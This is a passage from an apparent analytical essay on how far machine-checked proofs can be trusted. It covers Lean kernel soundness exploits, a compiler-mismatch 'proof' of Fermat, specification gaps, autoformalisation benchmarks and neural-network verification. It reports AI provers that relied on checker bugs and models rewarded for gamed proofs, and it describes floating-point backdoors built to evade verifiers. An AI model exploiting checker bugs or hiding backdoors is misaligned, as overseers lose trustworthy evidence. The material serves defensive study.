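| Skipped parameter (Collatz) | Week-old copy accepted the proof through a separate bug; current version rejects it | Has the same bug |
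| Equality answers that depend on order | Rejects both exploits | Not reported |
| Skipped safeguard on proofs | Accepted the false proof | Probably free of the bug |
| Reference-count overflow | Unaffected | Possibly affected, since it uses the Lean runtime |

The Lean project notes that all three of Selsam's routes need deliberately constructed input, so they matter only when a proof comes from an untrusted source. This is more reassuring for a mathematician who writes her own proofs than for certificate-producing AI, which relies on the checker to catch an unreliable model's errors. If developers train the model by rewarding accepted proofs, they also reward it for finding such input.

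Other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs. Carneiro recalls periodic news of unsoundness in Rocq, which he attributes to the many interacting features in its kernel. He says Lean's designers chose simpler foundations partly for this reason. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the Collatz affair, notes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

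### Faults outside the kernel

Some proofs depend on more than the kernel. Lean can run compiled code and accept the result as a step in a proof, which saves time on long calculations. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that this shortcut adds the whole compiler to the trusted base.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates the danger. While testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6, the company's researchers found a text-extraction function whose compiled version did not match its logical definition. Given a request for one byte at an extremely large position, the definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and the researchers used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few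 lines. The kernel was not at fault, and asking Lean to list the proof's axioms would have revealed an extra one that represents trust in the compiler. Comparator rejects proofs that use this shortcut.

In Lean versions before 4.20.0, an older bug let one of the search commands report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* found that at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI model trained to prove theorems, relied on this bug. Two were for problems from PutnamBench, a collection based on a university mathematics competition.

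Even a checker with its own correctness proof can fail at the interfaces between its components. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for the output of automated solvers. All their tests passed in every round, yet four of six independent reviews found faults. In one round, a reviewer constructed a symbol that two components read differently, and the system certified a spurious result.

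### The lean-zip experiment

A test of lean-zip gives some indication of how well verified software withstands attacks on the program rather than the proof. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, along with proofs about it. One of the main theorems is that, for any data smaller than 1 GB and at any compression level, compressing and then decompressing returns exactly the original data.

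*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the post's author had a Claude-based AI agent attack the program. He first removed an optional link to the original C library, leaving only Lean code. He also removed the theorems and documentation, because the agent might give up if it learned that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the program, including the decompressors and archive readers. It also used memory-checking tools and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib. Over 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory faults in the code generated from lean-zip itself. It did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered.

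The more serious bug was in the Lean runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. If n is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read far more data into them. A crafted 156-byte ZIP file triggered this. Every version of Lean up to that point had the bug, so other Lean programs that allocate byte arrays relied on the same faulty code.

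The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which no theorem covered. The parser used the size stated in a file's header without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip program avoids this by comparing the stated size with the actual file.

The experiment supports the claim that Lean code is memory-safe, but it hardly tests the theorem. The fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, so a decompressor that quietly returned the wrong data would have passed. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, while an attacker would send malformed files. The clean result on such files probably comes more from Lean's type system, which Claude also credited in its assessment, than from the proof that decompression reverses compression.

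### CompCert and Csmith

Researchers had found a similar pattern fifteen years earlier in CompCert, the verified C compiler. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), CompCert's theorem says that the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source program if the compiler succeeds and the source program never does anything that C leaves undefined.

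*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a program that generates random C programs for testing compilers. Each generated program needed a single correct meaning, so Csmith avoided 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves open. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the printed checksums. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

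CompCert also had bugs, but they were in the parts without proofs. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers' remark that CompCert had none of the middle-end bugs they had found in all other compilers. The middle end optimises a program after the compiler reads the source and before it writes machine code. Later testing with Csmith found cases in which CompCert stopped with an internal error, according to a reply to the blog post *Trust, But Verify*. Those were real defects, but they did not contradict the theorem, which applies only when compilation succeeds.

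CompCert's trusted base is still substantial. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists the logic of the proof assistant, the mechanism that turns the verified compiler into an OCaml program, the OCaml compiler and runtime, the formal definition of C, and several unproved steps at the beginning and end of compilation. Engineers can reduce how much of this base they rely on. The nuclear safety platform in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) compiles its code with CompCert but strictly avoids the extensions that lack proofs. The paper also cites tests on generated programs in which CompCert's bug rate was orders of magnitude lower than that of ordinary compilers.

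### How well the defences hold up

Defenders of machine-checked proof mainly argue that kernels are small enough to inspect, that independent checkers can catch each other's mistakes, and that many users test a base shared by many proofs.

A small kernel seems to help with repairs, since the Lean team fixed the Collatz bug within an hour of the report. But users have to trust more than the kernel's source code. The reference counter and the GMP library were both outside the kernel, and faults in either could still affect whether it accepted a proof.

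Independent checkers have a better record. Lean lists two kernels written in Rust and one written in Lean alongside the official C++ version, and invites anyone to submit another, on the grounds that disagreements expose bugs that a single kernel would miss. In 2026, nanoda rejected both exploits of the equality test and was not affected by the counter overflow. Two checkers that each made random, independent mistakes on one invalid proof in a thousand would both accept only one in a million. Those odds do not apply to an adversary, who needs only one bug in each checker and a file that triggers both, as Kumar's did.

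*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a critique of automated proof, blames nanoda's failure in the Collatz case on blind spots shared with the official kernel, but according to the postmortem, the two bugs were unrelated. The criticism does fit other cases. Lean4Lean inherited the Collatz bug because its treatment of these data types is a port of the official code, and nanoda accepted the same false proof as the official kernel when the safeguard on proofs failed. The critique also claims that most flaws will go undetected because so many proofs are generated. The 2026 record cannot settle that because it contains only the flaws that people found.

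The argument from many users is the weakest of the three when proofs come from a hostile source. Lean has more than 250,000 installations, but ordinary work rarely runs the code paths that these exploits used. Definitions written in the normal way could not trigger the Collatz bug, for example, because an earlier stage of Lean rejected the faulty expression. Most of the people who found the 2026 bugs were looking for them, often with strong AI models. The shared base did make the fixes more valuable, since every project can recheck its old proofs with the repaired kernel.

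Proving the checker correct is a more ambitious defence. Carneiro has begun doing this for Lean4Lean. *Keel* (2026) presents a finished example, a proof checker for the extension programs that the Linux kernel runs. Machine-checked proofs establish that it is logically sound, free of undefined behaviour and memory leaks, and bounded in its use of time and memory. Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped to write those proofs, and Keel's developers rely on Lean to catch any errors the models made. Trusting Keel therefore still requires trusting Lean, because a soundness bug in Lean could undermine Keel's proofs.

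For proofs written in good faith, the events of 2026 give little reason to doubt the kernel. For proofs from a capable AI system, the record supports relying on comparator and up-to-date versions of at least two kernels, though even that may fail. Max has bet Thomas $256 that within a year someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator and takes experts at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. He argues that training models to get proofs accepted will teach them to cheat. Thomas also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but he thinks exploits break easily and that experts can inspect an exported proof in too many ways for one to stay hidden for long. In the Collatz file, for example, writing the malformed definition out as ordinary Lean source produced an error.

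## Specifications and what they leave out

A sound checker confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. The definitions in that statement determine whether it is the one people needed. A specification is adequate if every system that satisfies it is safe in the sense people meant.

No formal proof can show that a formal specification S is adequate, because "safe in the sense people meant" is not a formal predicate. Engineers can write a more careful definition S′ and prove that everything satisfying S also satisfies S′, but they then need to know whether S′ is adequate, and eventually a person has to judge whether a formula matches what people meant.

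In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) divide the work in the same way for mathematics. Their system translates theorems and proofs from English into Lean. Lean can check that a translation is well formed and that its proof is complete, but a judge has to decide whether the formal theorem states the original one. They attribute the need for a judge to undecidability, but a judge would be necessary even if every formal question were decidable, because an English sentence cannot be formally proved equivalent to a formula.

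It is also easy to write an adequate specification that is useless. If no system satisfies S, then it is trivially true that every system satisfying S is safe. A useful specification must also allow at least one system that somebody would want to use.

### Three ways to get a specification wrong

The delivery robot can illustrate each fault. Let d(t) be the sensor's reading in metres at time t, and v(t) the robot's speed.

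A property can be too weak. Suppose the owners want the robot to stop before it reaches an obstacle, and they write

∀t ( d(t) ≤ 2.5 → ∃t′ ≥ t such that v(t′) = 0 )

The specification requires that whenever the sensor reads 2.5 m or less, the robot stands still at that moment or later. A robot that drives into a wall satisfies this requirement, because the wall stops it.

A property can also be true only because its condition never occurs. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. Suppose the owners write

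∀t ( d(t) < 0.1 → v(t) = 0 )

but the sensor cannot report distances below 0.2 m. The formula is then true of every robot with this sensor, including one without brakes. A verification tool would answer YES in both cases. Contradictory assumptions in a certificate do the same to a whole theorem.

Finally, a specification can omit a harm that nobody wrote down. Let x(t) be the robot's position and o the obstacle's, and take

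∀t ( x(t) = o → v(t) = 0 )

The robot stops correctly in front of a parked trolley and blocks a fire exit. The model contains positions and speeds but no exits, so it cannot express this harm. The crash in lean-zip's archive parser involved a similar omission, since no theorem covered the parser. A reader can find a weak or vacuous property by studying the formula and the model, but has to know about the corridors where the robot operates to notice that the model omits fire exits.

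Developers often learn of such gaps only when a system is in use. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) imagines a tool that proves inequalities for mathematicians. It returns a correct formal proof, but of a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted. Levine classes this as a gap in the definition of the desired behaviour, which the developers then go back and revise. Revising after a failure works well when the failure only wastes someone's afternoon, but if the first failure could be a catastrophe, the developers have to find the gap beforehand.

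### A formal definition of an aligned AI

A formal definition can differ greatly from its description in English, as it does in *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025). Li formalises a central theorem of decision theory in Lean and claims that the result provides machine-checked guarantees for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values and intentions.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern published the theorem in 1944. It concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each of a finite set of outcomes. An agent has a preference relation: p ≽ q means that it considers lottery p at least as good as q, and p ≻ q means that it considers p strictly better. The theorem has four axioms:

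- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- **Independence:** mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change their order.
- **Continuity:** if q lies between p and r, some mixtures of p and r are better than q and others are worse.

If the relation satisfies these axioms, there is a utility function u that gives each outcome a number, and the agent ranks lotteries by their average utility:

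p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x)

Li then defines an aligned AI as one whose preferences satisfy the axioms and some further requirements. The requirement about catastrophes amounts to this:

if x is catastrophic and p(x) > 0, then there is a lottery q with q ≽ p

This requirement does not ensure that the AI avoids choices that risk catastrophe, although the paper's commentary says it does. The requirement allows q to be p itself, and completeness, applied to p and p, gives p ≽ p. Every agent that satisfies the axioms therefore meets the requirement, even one that prefers catastrophe to every other outcome.

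Replacing ≽ with ≻ would help only a little. The requirement would then rule out catastrophe as one of the agent's favourite outcomes. Suppose u is 1 for a cure, 0.9 for a catastrophe and 0 for no change. Any lottery with some chance of catastrophe has an expected utility below 1, so a certain cure is strictly better and the agent meets the stricter requirement. But given a choice between catastrophe and no change, the agent would still choose catastrophe.

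Another requirement is meant to make the AI defer to people, but the code has it backwards. Write H(p, r) for "humans prefer p to r". The Lean version is equivalent to

if, for every r, H(p, r) implies H(q, r), then p ≽ q

The condition means that humans prefer q to everything they prefer p to, so they like q at least as much as p. But the code requires the AI to rank p at least as high as q. The paper's English explanation has the condition the right way round. If human preferences are complete and transitive, an AI that ranks all lotteries in the opposite order meets the coded requirement. An AI that agrees with humans about everything fails it if humans strictly prefer any lottery to another.

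The axioms contain a more basic error. Li's continuity axiom, which has the same form in the text and in the Lean code, applies whenever p ≽ q, q ≽ r and p ≻ r, so q can be p. In that case, the axiom requires some mixture of p and r, with a nonzero chance of each, to be strictly better than p. If p is a certain cure and r is no change, some gamble between the two would have to be better than the certain cure. But the independence axiom implies that the certain cure is better than every such gamble, which Li proves as a preliminary result. An agent can satisfy both axioms only by never strictly preferring one lottery to another. Requiring p ≻ q ≻ r in the axiom, as Li's worked example does, would have avoided the problem.

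As printed, the axioms allow only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries, including a guaranteed cure and a guaranteed catastrophe. This agent also meets the requirements about catastrophes and deference, since p ≽ q holds for every pair of lotteries, so it is the only aligned AI under the definition.

The paper's main theorems state that a utility function exists for any relation satisfying the axioms, and that it is unique up to a change of scale and zero point. Under the axioms as printed, the theorems apply only to an agent that is indifferent between all options and therefore has a constant utility function. The uniqueness proof has a separate case for non-constant functions, which never arises under these axioms. According to the appendix, the Lean code shown for existence mainly constructs the utility function u and proves some basic properties. The appendix outlines the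 remaining steps in prose.

These theorems prove nothing about alignment or avoiding catastrophe. The requirements are fields of a Lean structure, so classifying an AI as aligned requires a proof that it meets them. The code in the alignment section derives nothing from these requirements. Li claims "provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes", but the definition contains no bound.

The section on learning from human feedback has a different fault. It declares an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, that any preference relation fitting a non-empty set of human comparisons with no direct contradictions is complete and transitive. The axiom is false as written because the code ties the relation to expected utility only by default, and a user can override the default. If the only comparison is p over q, a relation that holds for that pair and no other fits the data but is not complete.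 Anyone who adds this axiom to Lean can therefore prove False.

The function that should calculate utilities is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome, although a comment in the code gives sample results of 0.85 for Apple shares and 0.72 for Microsoft. This mismatch doesn't require a bug in Lean, because the kernel does not check the English commentary.

### What a proof closes and what stays open

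Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, distinguishes two gaps through which a system can fail. The first is between the specification and the program, when the computer does not do what the specification requires. The second is between the world and the specification, when the computer meets the specification but the specification is wrong. A proof closes the first gap but not the second, and it does not rule out attacks through side channels, which bypass the formal model. Dougherty therefore regards verified software as one layer of defence among several, even when a particular module has no flaws.

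He is most confident about pure functions, whose output depends only on their input and which change nothing else. A sorting routine, for example, must return the same items it was given, in order, and little else is required of it. He does not think anyone can specify human values robustly, and he has similar doubts about physical domains such as mechanical engineering. An optimiser that searches hard for ways to satisfy a formula tends to find ones that violate the intention behind it, such as the robot that stops by hitting a wall. He calls it a straw man to suggest that formal methods should capture alignment in a specification and prove an AI correct.

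Steve Omohundro, who with Max Tegmark advocates building infrastructure with proofs of safety, is more optimistic about engineering. He points out that the world's approximately five million bridges rarely fail. Engineers design them using precise rules, equations and tables of material properties, and they know the conditions under which their models are valid. If someone writes these rules in Lean, a designer can prove that a given design follows them. Anyone can check the proof without trusting the designer, who may be incompetent, corrupt or an AI system.

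Critics have replied that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that follows every rule and still falls down. Omohundro agrees that today's practice would not withstand powerful adversaries. He wants proofs that cover every attack open to a specified class of adversaries. Such proofs require a model of what those adversaries can do, which raises the dispute over world models.

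The two positions are closer than they look. A proof that a design follows the rules closes Dougherty's gap between specification and product. The evidence that bridges that follow the rules stay up is empirical, and it comes from past bridges designed by engineers who were not searching for loopholes. If an AI system generates a million designs and keeps the cheapest one that passes the checker, that design can be at the edge of what the rules allow, even if the system is not hostile. Past bridges provide little evidence about such designs. Omohundro's proposal is therefore most convincing for designs similar to those that human engineers already build. Dougherty's objection matters more the further a search goes beyond them.

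### How often translation changes the meaning

Omohundro expects AI systems to do much of the formalising by turning textbooks, manuals and design documents into formal models, a process called autoformalisation. The best evidence on how well it works comes from mathematics, where informal statements are usually far more precise than safety requirements.

*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 178 problems at postgraduate to research level. Each system received a theorem and proof in ordinary mathematical language and had to write both in Lean. The best system combined Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.8, with a set of Lean tools called Numina-Lean-Agent. Lean accepted 61.8 per cent of its outputs, but only 11.2 per cent also matched the intended theorem. By this test, about 90 outputs were valid Lean for the wrong statement. Partial credit for statements that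 were partly right raised the score only to 18.3 per cent.

Specialised tools can do much better. Jana and colleagues tested translation into Lean on theorems and proofs for which they knew of no public Lean version, and counted a success if at least one of four attempts was semantically correct. Claude Code alone succeeded on 41.9 per cent and OpenAI's coding agent Codex on 34.1 per cent. When given AIProver as a tool, they succeeded on 79.8 and 62.4 per cent respectively. The remaining failures are not all changes of meaning, since a translation that Lean rejects also counts as a failure.

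Part of the difficulty is that, as Jana and colleagues note, developers train most such models on whether Lean accepts the proof, so a model gets full reward for proving the wrong theorem. They also cite results from the FaithformBench benchmark showing that systems often silently correct invalid steps in the informal proof they are translating. This is harmless if one only wants a true theorem, but an engineer who wants to know whether a safety argument is sound could submit a flawed one, get back a valid proof of a different argument, and never learn about the flaw.

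None of these benchmarks includes safety requirements. Experts can usually agree on what a mathematical theorem says, so they can check the translation against that meaning. For a requirement such as "the robot must not endanger anyone", they would first have to agree on what it means.

### Checking a specification

Vacuity is the easiest fault to test for. Engineers can ask a solver for a run in which d(t) is below 0.1, and if it proves that none exists, the robot's property is vacuous. For a set of axioms or a definition, they can construct an example that satisfies it. The example should be one that people would want, because consistency alone is too easy to show. The indifferent agent satisfies Li's axioms, but an attempt to prove that an ordinary agent with a non-constant utility function also satisfies them would have failed at the continuity axiom. Li's paper reports checking that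 utility-based preferences satisfy all the axioms, but the code shown for this check proves only independence.

The reverse test checks that the specification rejects systems that everyone agrees are bad. A robot without brakes would have shown that the vacuous property was vacuous, and an agent whose most preferred outcome is catastrophe would have shown the flaw in Li's requirement about catastrophes. Both tests take a few lines. Records of past accidents can supply more examples, but the method covers only failures that someone has seen or imagined.

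Another way to check a specification is to try to prove consequences that should follow from it. A correct specification for the robot should imply that the robot's speed is zero whenever it touches a wall. An attempt to prove this from the formula about stopping at some later time would fail, showing that the formula is too weak.

Han and colleagues turned this idea into an automatic test. For an intended theorem T, they write a set of smaller statements, called shadows, that follow from T and together imply it. If T is "if A, then B₁ and B₂", the shadows can be "if A, then B₁" and "if A, then B₂". A translation passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply it. A translation that concludes only B₁ fails because it does not imply the second shadow, while one that adds an unwanted conclusion fails because the shadows do not imply it. The test agreed with expert judgement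 in 98.8 per cent of cases, compared with 17.8 per cent for checking only whether Lean accepted the translation.

Any two theorems that Lean has proved imply each other, so logic alone does not explain this success. The test can distinguish such theorems because it runs fixed proofs, most of them a single step long, which usually fail if the translation has the wrong form. Safety specifications suit the method better in this respect, because only some systems satisfy a given specification, which makes an implication between two specifications informative.

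The shadows also depend on a reference version of T that people have to get right. Five mathematicians reviewed the benchmark, but the team still had to withdraw one topology problem because of an error in its reference statement. A new safety requirement usually has no reference version, only a list of expected consequences that may be incomplete.

Independent readers can catch some of what these tests miss. In *MAGENTA*, Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a system that solves competition problems with and without such a reader. The system finds an answer, writes a Lean statement that the answer is correct, and proves it. The reader is a language model that compares the Lean statement with the original problem before the proof begins. On 30 problems from a 2026 competition, the system with the reader produced 19 proofs, all with the right answer. Without the reader, it produced 11 proofs,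 and Lean accepted all of them even though 5 had a wrong answer.

The reader also increased the number of proofs, probably because it rejected statements that nobody could have proved. But the sample is small, and the experiment counted an error only when the final answer was wrong, so a Lean statement that misrepresented the problem but contained the right answer would have counted as correct. Leang and colleagues call the result a "soft certificate", because the proof is formally sound but its relevance to the original problem depends on a fallible judge.

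Readers with similar training may also overlook the same things. Several Lean experts could agree that the robot's formula matches the sentence "the robot stops at obstacles" without asking whether that sentence covers everything that matters. The building's fire officer is more likely to ask about the exits, but someone first has to explain the formula in words the officer can check.

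## Proofs about neural networks

Most proofs about trained networks start from an input whose desired answer is known and show that the network gives that answer for all inputs close to it. This avoids having to specify what counts as a pedestrian, for example.

### Robustness around one input

Let f be the network, x* the known input and S a set of acceptable outputs. The property is

∀x ( ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε → f(x) ∈ S )

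A robustness certificate is a proof that the output stays in S for every input x within distance ε of x*. Researchers call this set of inputs an ε-ball. For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single brightness value. If these values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, ε = 1/255 allows every value in the image to change by one step.

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest score. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) subtracts each other class's score from the intended class's score. The verifier then has to show that none of these differences is negative anywhere in the ball.

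A certificate of this kind covers one ball. If the network mistakes an image of a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a verifier may be able to prove that it makes the same mistake throughout the ball around that image. A new camera image usually lies outside every certified ball, so it needs its own proof.

A verifier is complete if it can prove every true property, and sound if it never reports a violated property as verified. Because verification is NP-hard, verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, and sometimes return "unknown".

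### Interval propagation by hand

The simplest sound method calculates a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, layer by layer. Consider a network with two inputs:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
y  = h1 + h2 - 1
```

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Let x₁ lie in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [−0.1, 0.1], which is the ball with ε = 0.1 around (1, 0). The property to prove is that y is positive.

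1. The smallest possible value of x₁ − x₂ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the largest is 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ also lies in [0.8, 1.2].
3. ReLU does not change positive numbers, so h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0.8, 1.2].
4. Therefore y lies between 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and 1.2 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.4.

This proves that y is positive for infinitely many inputs, but the limits are looser than they need to be. Both ReLU inputs are positive throughout the ball, so y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1, and its exact range is [0.8, 1.2]. To reach 0.6, x₂ would have to be 0.1 in h₁ and −0.1 in h₂ at the same time. The interval method allows this because it keeps only the limits of h₁ and h₂ and ignores that both depend on x₂.

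Loose bounds matter when the requirement is stricter. For example, the property y ≥ 0.7 is true, but the interval method cannot prove it. In a deep network, each layer's bounds inherit the looseness of the previous layer's, and the final range can become too wide to prove anything.

Tracking the shared inputs helps. Let x₁ = 1 + 0.1a and x₂ = 0.1b, where a and b lie between −1 and 1. Then h₁ = 1 + 0.1a − 0.1b and h₂ = 1 + 0.1a + 0.1b. The b terms cancel in the sum, leaving y = 1 + 0.2a, which gives the exact range. A set described in this way is a zonotope. The CROWN family of methods similarly passes linear formulas through the network instead of plain numbers.

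These methods are exact here only because both ReLUs always receive positive numbers. If a ReLU's input z can range from −1 to 1, its graph bends at zero and no single linear formula matches it, so the verifier has to enclose the graph between straight lines. The upper line is (z + 1)/2, which allows an output of 0.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0.

### Branch and bound

Solvers can tighten loose bounds by splitting the problem into smaller ones. Suppose a solver cuts the range of x₂ in half. For x₂ in [−0.1, 0], the difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [0.9, 1.2] and the sum x₁ + x₂ in [0.8, 1.1], so y is at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The other half gives the same bound by symmetry, so y ≥ 0.7 over the whole region. The interval method could not prove this without the split.

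Splitting the range of x₂ into n equal slices gives a lower limit of 0.8 − 0.2/n on y, so proving y ≥ 0.79 takes 20 slices. Splitting x₁ instead would not help, because the slice with x₁ in [0.9, 1.0] still has a lower limit of 0.6. Choosing what to split is therefore much of the skill in designing a solver.

In branch and bound, the solver calculates bounds for each piece of the problem, discards the pieces for which it has proved the property and splits the rest. If it finds an input that violates the property, it returns that input as a counterexample.

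Splitting input ranges is practical only when a network has few inputs. Halving the range of every value in a small colour image with 3,072 values would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. For larger networks, solvers usually split on neurons instead, treating separately the cases in which a ReLU's input is positive and negative. ReLU is linear in each case, so its bend no longer loosens the bounds. If k neurons have inputs that could take either sign, there can still be 2ᵏ cases, but with good bounds the solver often reaches an answer after checking far fewer.

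### What verifiers could do in 2026

The best comparison of such tools is an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, and each problem had a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems (94 per cent), with 1,982 claimed proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that does no splitting, solved 1,551.

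The winner's results on a few of the sets show how uneven the problems are:

| Problem set | Parameters in each network | Claimed proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
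| Traffic signs, with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGG-16 was the largest network, and its problems ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 values in the image. The vision transformers are more than 1,800 times smaller, but the winning verifier failed on them much more often. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than VGG-16, and every transformer problem involved a change of 1/255 to every value. The transformer set also excluded problems that a basic method could prove. The size of a network is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, and a success rate depends heavily on the choice of problems.

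The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reported successes on networks with up to a million neurons and noted that most work concerned robustness for images. Images still dominate, but the 2026 competition also included properties of power grids, database systems and forecasts of when aircraft parts will wear out.

Proofs are most informative for networks with few inputs, because a proof can cover the region that engineers care about. The ACAS Xu networks advise pilots which way to turn, and their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Another set of problems involved proving safety properties of control systems throughout a bounded state space with two to six dimensions.

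Developers can train image classifiers to be easier to verify, but accuracy remains limited. Ladner and colleagues report that one network correctly classified 83.5 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, and that α,β-CROWN could certify the correct answer at ε = 2/255 for 66.0 per cent. For a network trained for ε = 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

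A claimed proof in the competition is also weaker evidence than a counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a tool that reports that a property holds does not have to supply a checkable proof. The organisers accept the report unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. For example, SobolBox estimates the range of outputs from samples, and its developer describes its positive verdicts as unsound. The competition still credited it with 204 verified properties.

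The 200 transformer problems are another example. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all of them, while the winner managed 123. ACT's other 77 claims may be right. No tool found a counterexample, but that is weak support because the people who set the problems had already removed most of those with counterexamples that a standard attack could find. On a separate set with deliberately hidden counterexamples, NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN received one. The organisers want to eventually require proofs for positive verdicts.

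### What TorchLean checks

A checker for such proofs needs a formal definition of the network. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) provides one in the proof assistant Lean. Developers usually train a network in one program, then export it to another format for the verifier to analyse. The export may change how the network pads an image or which inputs it ignores, and the proof is then about a different network. TorchLean instead runs the network and calculates bounds from the same formal description. It can also call fast code on graphics processors, but its developers label this an unverified boundary.

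TorchLean can also import results from α,β-CROWN. When that solver finishes a branch-and-bound run, it can export a file that lists the final pieces of the input region, the lower bounds it calculated for each and the thresholds those bounds must exceed. According to TorchLean's *Verification Certificates*, a page of its documentation, Lean checks that

- every piece lies inside the original input region,
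- every piece marked as verified has at least one lower bound above its threshold, and
- the dimensions and other entries in the file are consistent.

For the two-input network, the file could list two pieces, x₂ in [−0.1, 0] and x₂ in [0, 0.1], each with a lower bound of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.65. Lean would confirm that both pieces lie in the region and that 0.7 exceeds 0.65. But it does not recalculate the bounds from the network, so it would also accept a lower bound of 5, and the solver's arithmetic remains in the trusted base.

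The documented checks also don't require the pieces to cover the whole region. If the solver had cut x₂ into three pieces and left out the middle one, the file could still pass. An engineer relying on the result would need to check coverage as well.

TorchLean distinguishes this structural check from two stronger checks that its developers could add. Lean could recalculate each bound and compare it with the one in the file, or check a full proof that the bound calculation is sound. For now, a passed check shows that the file is consistent but does not prove that the network is robust.

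### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most verifiers prove properties of the network as a mathematical function on real numbers, but a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds off the rest. Because of this rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In 64-bit arithmetic with the usual rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 gives 2⁵³. If a computer adds up 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts it again, the result is 512. If it starts with 2⁵³ and adds the ones individually, each sum rounds back to 2⁵³, and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves 0.

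Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to attack neural network verifiers. For a pretrained network, they searched for inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. They concluded that a verifier must model floating-point effects accurately or conservatively, both in the network's calculations and in its own.

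Szász and colleagues showed that even a verifier that rounds carefully can correctly bound a network's output in exact arithmetic while the deployed network produces something outside those bounds. To demonstrate this, they added neurons to a network that recognises handwritten digits. These neurons compute sums like the one above, and an unexpected result activates a backdoor that makes the network give wrong answers.

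The networks classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly with the backdoor inactive and 0.11 per cent with it active. One of them failed on a graphics processor when it received images one at a time but worked normally with batches of ten, because the batch size changed the order of addition. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration missed both a backdoor that responds to the precision of the arithmetic and the hardest of the backdoors that respond to the order of addition. This second backdoor never activated in the eight environments they tried, so they showed only that some permissible order of addition would trigger it.

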